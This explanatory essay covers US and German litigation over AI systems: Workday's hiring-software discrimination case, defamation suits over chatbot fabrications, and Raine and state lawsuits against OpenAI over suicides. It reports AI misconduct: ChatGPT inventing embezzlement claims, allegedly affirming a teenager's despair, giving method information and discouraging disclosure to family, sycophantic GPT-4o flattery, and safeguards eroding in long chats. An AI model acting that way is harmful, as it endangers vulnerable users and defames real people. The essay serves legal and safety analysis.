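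Lawyers call intentional discrimination disparate treatment, as when an employer rejects a woman because she is 55. Disparate impact arises when a practice that looks neutral produces unequal results for a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in 1971, in a case against Duke Power, a North Carolina utility. The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. The workers won without proving that the company intended to exclude them. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal statute against job discrimination.

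A claimant must identify a practice and prove that it caused a significant disparity. Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. The claimant still wins if the employer refused an alternative that would have served the business as well with less disparity. Disparate-impact liability is therefore not quite strict liability, because a good enough reason for the practice defeats the claim.

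Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case in San Francisco, dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on impact. She also had to decide whether Workday could be a defendant. The federal statutes cover employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, and Workday said it was only a software vendor. In January 2024, according to the law firm Proskauer, Lin agreed that Mobley had not alleged enough to treat Workday as an employment agency, but she let him amend his complaint. He added the theories that Workday was an indirect employer or an agent.

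The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agent theory that July in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly given Workday a traditional hiring task, rejecting candidates or passing them on to an interview. Mobley alleged that the software did more than apply the employers' own criteria by rote. An online form that rejects anyone without a nursing licence only enforces the hospital's rule, whereas a program that grades nurses by comparing them with earlier recruits takes part in the decision. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains that the agent theory is meant to stop employers from escaping liability by delegating hiring. Without it, an employer could blame the software, and the vendor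 could respond that it wasn't the employer.

Lin went further on California law in June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she ruled an agent is directly liable for its own conduct under the state's employment statute, whether or not the employer is liable. Applicants who live elsewhere can also sue under that statute because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Both rulings took the applicants' allegations as true, so neither established that the software discriminates.

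### One policy or thousands of hiring decisions

Few rejected applicants could afford to sue a large company alone. The federal age discrimination statute lets people with similar claims opt in to one collective action. In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed such an action in *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The applicants needed only substantial allegations that a single policy had affected them all, and they pointed to the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people over forty. Lin reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight.

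Workday objected that it doesn't recommend candidates, so no one could have missed out on a recommendation. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the company's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". Workday also warned that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the people affected should not be kept from learning of the suit just because the alleged discrimination was widespread. In practice, the order only let the applicants send notices, and more than 15,000 people joined.

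The legal basis of their claim is in dispute. In January 2026, according to the trade publication HR Dive, Workday argued that the age statute protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have read it that way, although Lin's own district court reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. Lin sided with the applicants and, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately. A later appeal could still end the age claims without a ruling on whether the software was biased.

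### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test for disparate impact compares groups' selection rates. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 treated a rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if an employer's software passes 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 36 of 200 from another, the selection rates are 30% and 18%. The second rate is 60% of the first, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

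| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Second group | 200 | 36 | 18% |

The ratio of the two rates is 18 / 30 = 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold. The software would have had to pass 48 members of the second group to reach it.

The ratio measures the size of a gap but not whether chance could explain it. If the software had passed 3 applicants out of 10 from one group and 2 out of 10 from the other, the ratio would be 0.67, but selecting one more applicant from the second group would remove the gap. Statisticians therefore also compare the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce. In the earlier example, that variation has a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points, so the 12-point gap is 2.8 standard deviations. Courts have often treated a gap of two or three standard deviations as unlikely to be due to chance.

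In very large samples, the two measures can give conflicting results. According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants' class motion puts the disparity in rejections at more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. Those figures make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they do not show that the gap is large. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 30% and 28.8% would differ by more than 18 standard deviations, but their ratio, 0.96, would easily pass the four-fifths test.

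Neither measure identifies a cause. Suppose that the employer in the example was filling two jobs, and that its software passed half the applicants for one and a tenth of those for the other, whatever their group. If 100 members of the first group applied for each job, 50 + 10 = 60 would get through. If 40 members of the second group applied for the easier job and 160 for the harder one, 20 + 16 = 36 would. The overall ratio is still 0.6, even though the software passed both groups at the same rate within each job. This is why Workday insists on looking at jobs one by one, and why a low ratio should prompt an inquiry rather than settle it. The business-necessity defence depends on whether a screening criterion predicts good work, which the ratio doesn't measure.

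Despite these limits, an auditor can run the test with little more than a list of applicants, their groups and the results. Nobody has to simulate an attack, because the people at risk are ordinary applicants and last year's applications are usually a fair guide to next year's. The auditor also doesn't need to know whether a bias was intended, because the rates come out the same whether the model learned it from old records or a programmer put it there on purpose. An employer can run the test on archived applications before relying on the software.

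### Who gets to see the results

So if Workday's features produce a disparity, testing could have found it, but the applicants have had great trouble obtaining the evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* explains that in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had selected it and the testing was done to provide legal advice. Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that this did not waive the privilege.

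Beeler also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand the data from them. Some customers had responded to subpoenas from the applicants' lawyers by telling them to ask Workday instead. The applicants did win access to Workday's reports on the make-up of its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, and Beeler thought the reports might show what it knew about disparities.

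Maatman and colleagues conclude that companies should have lawyers direct their bias testing. This is sound advice for a defendant because it can help keep the results confidential, but it weakens one of the main advantages of the four-fifths test, which is that anyone with the figures can check the result. The confidentiality is also limited, since a company that relied on its test results at trial would probably have to disclose them.

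The latest filings show the effects of these gaps. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify classes for age, sex, disability and race, arguing that individual suits would be unrealistically expensive. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000 people who opted in, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

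Workday also points out that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to infer much from any one rejection. Even an email at 1:30 in the morning might come from a fixed rule that the employer wrote, with no AI involved. But most applicants get rejection or silence from most employers, so a test for impact would have to compare the rates at which the two sets of employers rejected each group. The declarations do not include that comparison.

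Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, Workday wants her to dismiss the claims of those who joined but leave them free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Other cases suggest that suing individually would be hard. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions showing that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim before any court decides whether it used AI.

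### Should liability need intent?

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the job discrimination statutes, had filed a brief supporting Mobley the year before. A president cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the 1991 provision and private claimants can still sue under it. State laws such as California's are also unaffected. Mobley's case has continued because these laws remain in force.

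The main argument against impact liability in the order is that such liability presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ and so pushes employers to balance their workforce by race. The four-fifths rule adds to this concern by giving employers a numerical target. Adjusting applicants' scores by race to reach 0.8 would be disparate treatment, and Title VII expressly forbids it. Workday's complaint is narrower. It did not choose who applied for each job or how each employer used a grade, so it thinks it is unfair to be held responsible for the combined result.

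If the law required intent, it would be almost impossible to hold anyone liable for a biased program. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, for example, failed early, long before anyone had examined the software. Ayres and Balkin's case for objective standards fits hiring well, because a scoring model has no prejudice for a court to discover. A vendor can also look for a remedy much more easily than a company that relies on a thousand recruiters, because it can remove one input after another, rerun the same applications, and see whether the gap narrows without making the predictions worse.

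The business-necessity defence answers much of the order's objection, since an employer may keep a valid criterion even if outcomes differ between groups. Some pressure to hire to a quota remains, because proving validity costs money and a quota may look cheaper. That is a better reason to make validation easier or to require stricter proof of causation than to require intent, which software cannot have.

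### ChatGPT's false accusation

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights. In 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist, repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that both men had ties to. According to the ABA Journal, the chatbot answered that Walters was accused of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. ChatGPT had invented the accusation. Riehl had seen it make things up before, and within about 90 minutes he knew it had done so again. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

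American defamation law requires him to prove more than employment law requires of Mobley. Since 1974 the Supreme Court has barred states from imposing liability without fault for false statements on matters of public concern. A private person must prove at least negligence, and a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

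Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order at length. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own. First, a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of fact. The chatbot had warned him about errors, the lawsuit was more recent than its training data, and he did not believe what it wrote.

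Her second reason was lack of fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew that the system would produce falsehoods. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error "no matter the care it took". Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He also did not rebut expert testimony for OpenAI that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce such errors. She classed Walters as a public figure, and the same evidence defeated his claim of actual malice.

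Finally, Walters admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). Georgia law allows punitive damages for defamation only if the claimant has first asked for a correction or retraction, which Walters had not done.

The ruling is a poor guide to how courts would decide stronger cases. Goldman, a law professor who thought the suit hopeless, observes that if general warnings are enough to defeat a claim, nobody will ever win one of this kind. He also doubts that industry practice is a useful measure of care when OpenAI largely sets that practice. Walters might have done better with evidence that the company had left out a specific, affordable safeguard, such as checking an accusation against the document the user had asked about.

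### Later suits over AI statements

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with his lawsuit against Google. He alleges that its AI products described him as a child rapist and as a man who had shot someone in the leg, among other things, and Google does not contend that any of it is true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. She distinguished the Walters ruling because Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, and because Cason had decided what a reasonable reader would think only after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams also declined to consider Google's warnings at this stage, because nothing before her showed which users had seen which warning.

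To show that other people had read the falsehoods, Starbuck relies partly on a response from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe this response from a system he accused of constant falsehood. Adams let the figure stand because a claim in Delaware needs only to be conceivable at this stage. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, the figure may just be plausible text that the AI generated. Google's own records would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now seek them as the case proceeds.

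In Germany, two Munich publishers have already obtained an order against Google. The company's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had associated the publishers with scams and subscription traps. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) relays a report that the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against repeating the claims. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, since none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the misconduct. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court did not accept that being able to disprove a statement normally excuses whoever made it. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the ruling.

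Section 230, a US federal provision, protects websites from liability for what other people post, including defamation. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that it would not cover an accusation generated by a company's AI system, because the company then supplies the content. Claimants would still need to prove fault. A prompt complaint may help them do so, because a company that keeps publishing a falsehood after receiving proof of the error can no longer claim that it did not know.

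### What each claimant had to prove, and could obtain

A measured error rate has a different legal meaning in each case. A test on thousands of questions about real people could have measured how often ChatGPT invents accusations, but it would not have identified the sentence about Walters. Cason held that knowing of such errors in general is not negligence. For Mobley, a difference in rates is the first element of the claim, and nobody has to explain why the software gave him a low grade, if it graded him at all.

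| | *Mobley v. Workday* | *Walters v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prove | A significant disparity between groups | A false and damaging statement about him that reached someone else |
| Link to the defendant | A specific practice caused the disparity, and Workday acted as the employers' agent | OpenAI's system produced the statement |
| State of mind | None for the impact claims | Negligence, or actual malice for a public figure |
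| Money available | Mainly lost pay | Proven losses, with presumed or punitive damages only on proof of actual malice |
| Result by December 2026 | Undecided | Judgment for OpenAI |

Attribution was easy for Walters because Riehl had the text and everyone knew which system had written it. The applicants must connect a rejection to a feature that the employer may never have switched on, which is the hardest part of their case.

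Mobley can win without proving intent, but he would recover less money that way. Title VII allows compensation for distress, and punitive damages, only for intentional discrimination. A claimant who proves impact alone can get lost pay and a court order to change the practice. The age statute doubles lost pay if the violation was wilful, so evidence of what Workday knew could still matter a good deal. No court has yet decided how much pay a vendor would owe to someone it was never going to employ.

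To recover more money, Walters would have had to prove a worse state of mind. Product liability, which the families of some chatbot users have relied on, was a poor alternative because it mainly covers physical injury and property damage. A correction would have cost OpenAI little, but he never asked for one. The Munich publishers, by contrast, demanded that Google stop. When its response fell short, they sought an injunction, which German law grants without proof of fault.

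## Chatbots and suicidal users: Raine v. OpenAI and the state lawsuits

Families whose relatives died after long conversations with a chatbot rely mainly on product liability law. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian argue that ChatGPT is a defective product that contributed to their son's suicide. OpenAI responds that he misused it. Several states have since sued the company, mostly under consumer protection laws that do not require them to prove what caused any particular death.

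### What the parents allege and what OpenAI answers

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon writing to it about suicidal thoughts. He died on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims. Four concern defective design and failure to warn, each pleaded under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action. The wrongful death claim seeks compensation for the family's own loss, while the survival action covers claims Adam could have brought himself.

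The parents allege that over several months ChatGPT's replies affirmed Adam's despair, gave him information about methods, and discouraged him from letting his family find out. Courthouse News quotes their claim that the chatbot was "functioning exactly as designed", because OpenAI had built it to validate whatever a user expressed. This makes the alleged behavior misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense.

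Eliza Orlins, a public defender who campaigns for AI regulation, gives the complaint's figures in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*. ChatGPT mentioned it about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI's automatic monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the conversations continued. Orlins also reports that in February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its published list of content that the model must refuse, and instead told the model to take care in risky situations. The parents' lawyers have since argued that OpenAI's misconduct was intentional, not just reckless. The rule change could help to show that OpenAI knew of a danger, but not that it wanted anyone to be hurt.

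OpenAI's answer, filed in November 2025, denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* quotes the company's claim that the harm came from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. OpenAI also objected that Adam was a minor without parental consent. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claims that ChatGPT pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions. The parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested the pretext he used to disguise them. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using the chatbot the way the company had programmed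 it to act.

No jury has heard the case. In February 2026 a California court coordinated it with similar suits, so one San Francisco judge handles trial preparation, but each family must still prove its own claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the lawyers' motion, which described eight of the cases, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The cases were still pending on December 1, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared.

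### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under California law, someone hurt by a tangible product, such as a faulty ladder, can sue the maker without proving carelessness, but someone hurt by a service, such as an accountant's bad advice, must prove it. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains this distinction and argues that software features belong in the product category. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company made a similar argument in October 2026 to a Florida federal court hearing three suits over a mass shooting. The European Union has settled the question for its own courts by defining software as a product.

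American courts have also long distinguished between an object and the ideas it carries. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the physical book was a product but the information in it was not. It distinguished earlier rulings that had treated aeronautical charts as products, reasoning that a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

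*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the first major ruling on how the law classifies a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional personas. She sued the app's maker and Google in a Florida federal court, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, from Moody's, explains that Conway allowed product claims based on the app's features, such as its lack of age checks, but not claims based on the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

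Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* nevertheless describes the product question as open, with good reason, because Conway decided only whether the allegations were enough for the case to continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. No jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which does not bind judges in California.

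Conway's distinction is hard to apply to the main allegation in *Raine*. A missing age check is clearly a feature, but a tendency to validate the user exists only in the sentences the model writes. The parents can argue that nobody at OpenAI wrote those sentences. The company chose training methods that made agreement more likely across millions of conversations, which looks more like engineering than publishing. OpenAI can answer that an order to make the replies less agreeable would still regulate what they express. The parents' argument seems stronger than OpenAI's for a tendency that engineers can measure and adjust, but weaker for any single remark.

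Recent social media cases give the families some support. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user, and in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta expects to win on appeal. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the judge distinguished harm caused by design features from harm caused by content. That distinction is easier to draw for an endless feed, which works the same way whatever it displays, than for a chatbot. But the verdict rested on negligence, which does not require a product. If OpenAI persuades the court that ChatGPT is a service, the families could still pursue negligence, though they would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

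### Defects, warnings and foreseeable misuse

If ChatGPT is a product, California offers two ways to prove that its design was defective. One is to show that it performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). It suits them because jurors need no expert to decide whether parents expect a homework aid to discuss suicide with their child for months. It works less well for deciding how a model should handle a request that might be fiction, because ordinary consumers have few settled expectations about that.

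The other way is to weigh the design's dangers against its benefits, taking into account the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. Once a family has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports one of the parents' best arguments on this point: OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

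The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, make a similar argument. She died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly guided her through stopping her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's public rules firmly prohibit reproducing copyrighted text but let users override the guidance against medical advice. This shows that OpenAI knew how to write a firm rule, though one might not work as well in medicine, where a blanket refusal would also withhold useful information.

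Which design is safer is disputed for suicide as well. The Raines want the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT end any conversation that mentions self-harm or suicide, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*. But a person who confides in a chatbot may have told nobody else, and cutting them off could worsen their isolation. The rule would also end a student's conversation about suicide in *Hamlet*. A model that withholds information about suicide methods, keeps encouraging the person to seek help, and brings in a human when the danger is high would largely avoid these problems. The parents need only one feasible design that was safer than OpenAI's, and it can differ from the one they want the court to order.

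A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker fails to warn of a danger that it knew of or could have discovered. In this case, OpenAI could have warned parents that its safeguards might weaken over a long conversation. The Raines would have to show that they would have acted on such a warning, perhaps by limiting Adam's use. OpenAI's general warning about factual errors helped it against Walters, but that warning doesn't cover the risk of a child becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

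In product liability, misuse means using a product in a way its maker did not intend, whether or not the user wishes anyone harm. This covers more than the misuse that incident databases record. A maker must allow for misuse that it could foresee. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chairmaker whose chairs collapse under them cannot claim that this use was unforeseeable. OpenAI had written a rule against asking about self-harm, trained its model to suggest helplines, and run a program to detect such messages. Each is evidence that it expected some users to do what Adam did.

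The user's violation of the terms of use may matter more when jurors divide the fault. California reduces an award by the injured person's share of the fault, so if a jury put the loss at $10 million and assigned the user 30% of the fault, the family would receive $7 million. Jurors may be reluctant to assign much of the fault to a 16-year-old in crisis.

### What caused the death

OpenAI points to other causes. According to Thubron, the company states in its filing that Adam told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, people he trusted had ignored his appeals for help, and he had increased a medication that worsened his depression. Under California law, ChatGPT need only have been a substantial factor in his death, so a history of illness does not defeat the claim, but it makes it harder to show that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently.

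That somebody discussed suicide with a chatbot before dying proves little by itself. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they died at the average rate, the total would be

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 a year,

or about 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. It might raise that number or lower it, and a list of tragic cases cannot settle which. A family has to rely on evidence from its own case.

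Chat logs provide an unusual amount of such evidence, since they record what the user and the system wrote and when. Jurors can see whether a person's plans became firmer after particular replies, and the monitoring flags show what OpenAI's software had detected by then. Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* reports that The New York Times examined more than 270,000 messages in Wan's case and counted at least 158 occasions on which she expressed worry. A blood sample taken after her death also showed very little of the drug. Doctors can therefore connect the alleged advice to a physical change, which they cannot do with a state of mind.

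But a chat log leaves out whatever happened offline, and if it is very long, each side can pick the passages that help its case. OpenAI accuses the Raines of quoting selectively and has filed Adam's logs under seal. Even a complete log cannot show what Adam would have done if the chatbot had replied differently.

The cause of death can differ between families, and even between two deaths in one family. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, say he had no history of mental illness, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to blame an earlier condition. Two other suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT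 provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let both suits continue because the causes of the two deaths may be separate questions.

Intent also affects causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a defendant who intentionally causes serious distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in a suicide. If the defendant was only negligent, the suicide usually breaks the chain of causation unless the person could not control the impulse. The Raines therefore have a reason to allege intentional misconduct. They can also argue that a suicide should not excuse a company whose safeguards were meant to prevent suicide.

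The Volokh Conspiracy notes that four of the coordinated cases rely on a California statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The families argue that the statute sets a standard of care, so violating it amounts to negligence. But a violation requires someone to have acted deliberately. A model has no intent, in Ayres and Balkin's view, and OpenAI's staff probably did not know of the conversations.

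### Why testing missed the problem

OpenAI gave a partial explanation in "Helping people when they need it most", a blog post published the day the Raines sued. It wrote that its safeguards work best in short, common exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but break its rules many messages later.

A language model bases each reply on the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. After hundreds of messages, the conversation makes up most of this input, and its tone and the model's earlier concessions can shape the next reply. The model may continue the pattern with a reply it would never give to the same question from a new user. ChatGPT also has a memory feature that brings details from past conversations into new ones, and OpenAI switched it on by default, according to the Florida Attorney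 General's Office's *Complaint* (2026).

A test of 1,000 dangerous questions, each in a new conversation, therefore misses the failure that OpenAI described. Red-teaming can also miss it if testers push for a forbidden answer and stop once they get one. A distressed teenager may return every night for months, sometimes for help with homework and sometimes in despair. OpenAI's claim that Adam evaded its safeguards makes him sound like an attacker. Even if he did evade them, a safeguard that a child can talk his way past has failed under foreseeable use, and developers need to test for such failures separately from hacking.

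An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, passed standard checks but made the model worse. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025, two weeks after Adam's death, so it played no part in his case. The company began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

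The standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the measurements over the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision. Seven suits filed that November allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o itself too early, despite internal warnings about sycophancy and manipulation (Fortune, 2025). Proof of such warnings would move the case from negligence towards recklessness.

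The size of ChatGPT's audience helps to explain why a user trial would miss the danger. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that comes to

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

If ChatGPT handled 99% of its conversations with suicidal users well, 12,000 people a week would still get a bad reply. A trial with 100,000 randomly chosen users would include only about 150 suicidal users, and approval from the other 99,850 would hide any harm to those 150 in the average rating. To detect that harm, developers have to seek out these conversations.

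The same arithmetic limits what an alert system can do. A detector that caught 90% of those 1.2 million people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would raise about 1.1 million correct alerts and 8 million false ones each week, so about seven in eight would be false. A company might accept that rate for showing a helpline number, but hardly for calling the police. Adam's 377 flagged messages are a stronger signal than a single alert because they came from one account, and OpenAI could have looked at the pattern.

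OpenAI began testing for such failures more directly. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. It also reported reliability above 95% on a separate set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Clinicians who judged its models' replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so part of the remaining error may reflect disagreement about what a good reply is.

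In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, assessed ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk. The chatbot offered no helpline or other resource in response to 25% of more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* reports OpenAI's objection that some tests may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. This objection is more persuasive for alerts to parents than for missing helpline numbers. The 25% is also a rate per prompt, so it does not measure how replies change over months of ordinary conversation.

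If Mathias Habib's parents are right, his case would suggest that the weakness persisted after OpenAI's changes. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them. OpenAI had introduced parental controls the previous autumn, but IBTimes UK notes Texas's complaint that these are optional and send alerts only in limited circumstances. Optional controls do little for a family that sees no reason to worry.

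### What the states want

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. On October 14, eight more states sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share lawyers and long passages of text. They mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

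This approach avoids much of the dispute over causation. To prove a deceptive trade practice, a state generally has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead consumers, not that they led to a particular death. Internal warnings and poor test results become evidence that the advertising was false. OpenAI can reply that it described its safeguards without promising that they never fail, so the wording of its claims will matter.

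| | Court orders sought | Money sought |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 1 | An end to the alleged deception and to a "public nuisance" | More than $50,000, the minimum for the court to hear the case, with Altman personally liable |
| Eight states, October 14 | Changes to ChatGPT, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Some seek deletion of minors' data | Civil penalties, damages, and profits from young users who were harmed |
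| Texas, October 23 | No use by minors, verified age checks, and independent approval before each new model reaches Texans | Over $1 million, including up to $10,000 per violation |

*8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (Report, 2026) describes the eight states' demands. *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (Mint) adds the deletion of data, and *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) adds the recovery of profits. Oregon sued on November 17 for $2.035 billion, according to *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), an announcement for the state's justice department. Freedom Bunker reports that Oregon based the sum on the number of children who use ChatGPT or have access to it. That number measures exposure to a risk more than injury, and the state will have to show why each exposed child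 represents a loss.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a clean river. The claim appeals to states because a court can order a company to remove the danger for everybody. But judges have disagreed about extending nuisance law to products. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, partly because it found nuisance law poorly suited to harm from a lawful product.

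The proposed orders also vary in how closely they match the alleged harm. Age checks and crisis alerts address what happened to Adam Raine. A limit on self-improving models addresses a different danger. The approval scheme Texas wants would have a state court supervise releases that legislators usually regulate. Barring minors altogether would protect some but deprive others of a tutor or the first place they ask for help.

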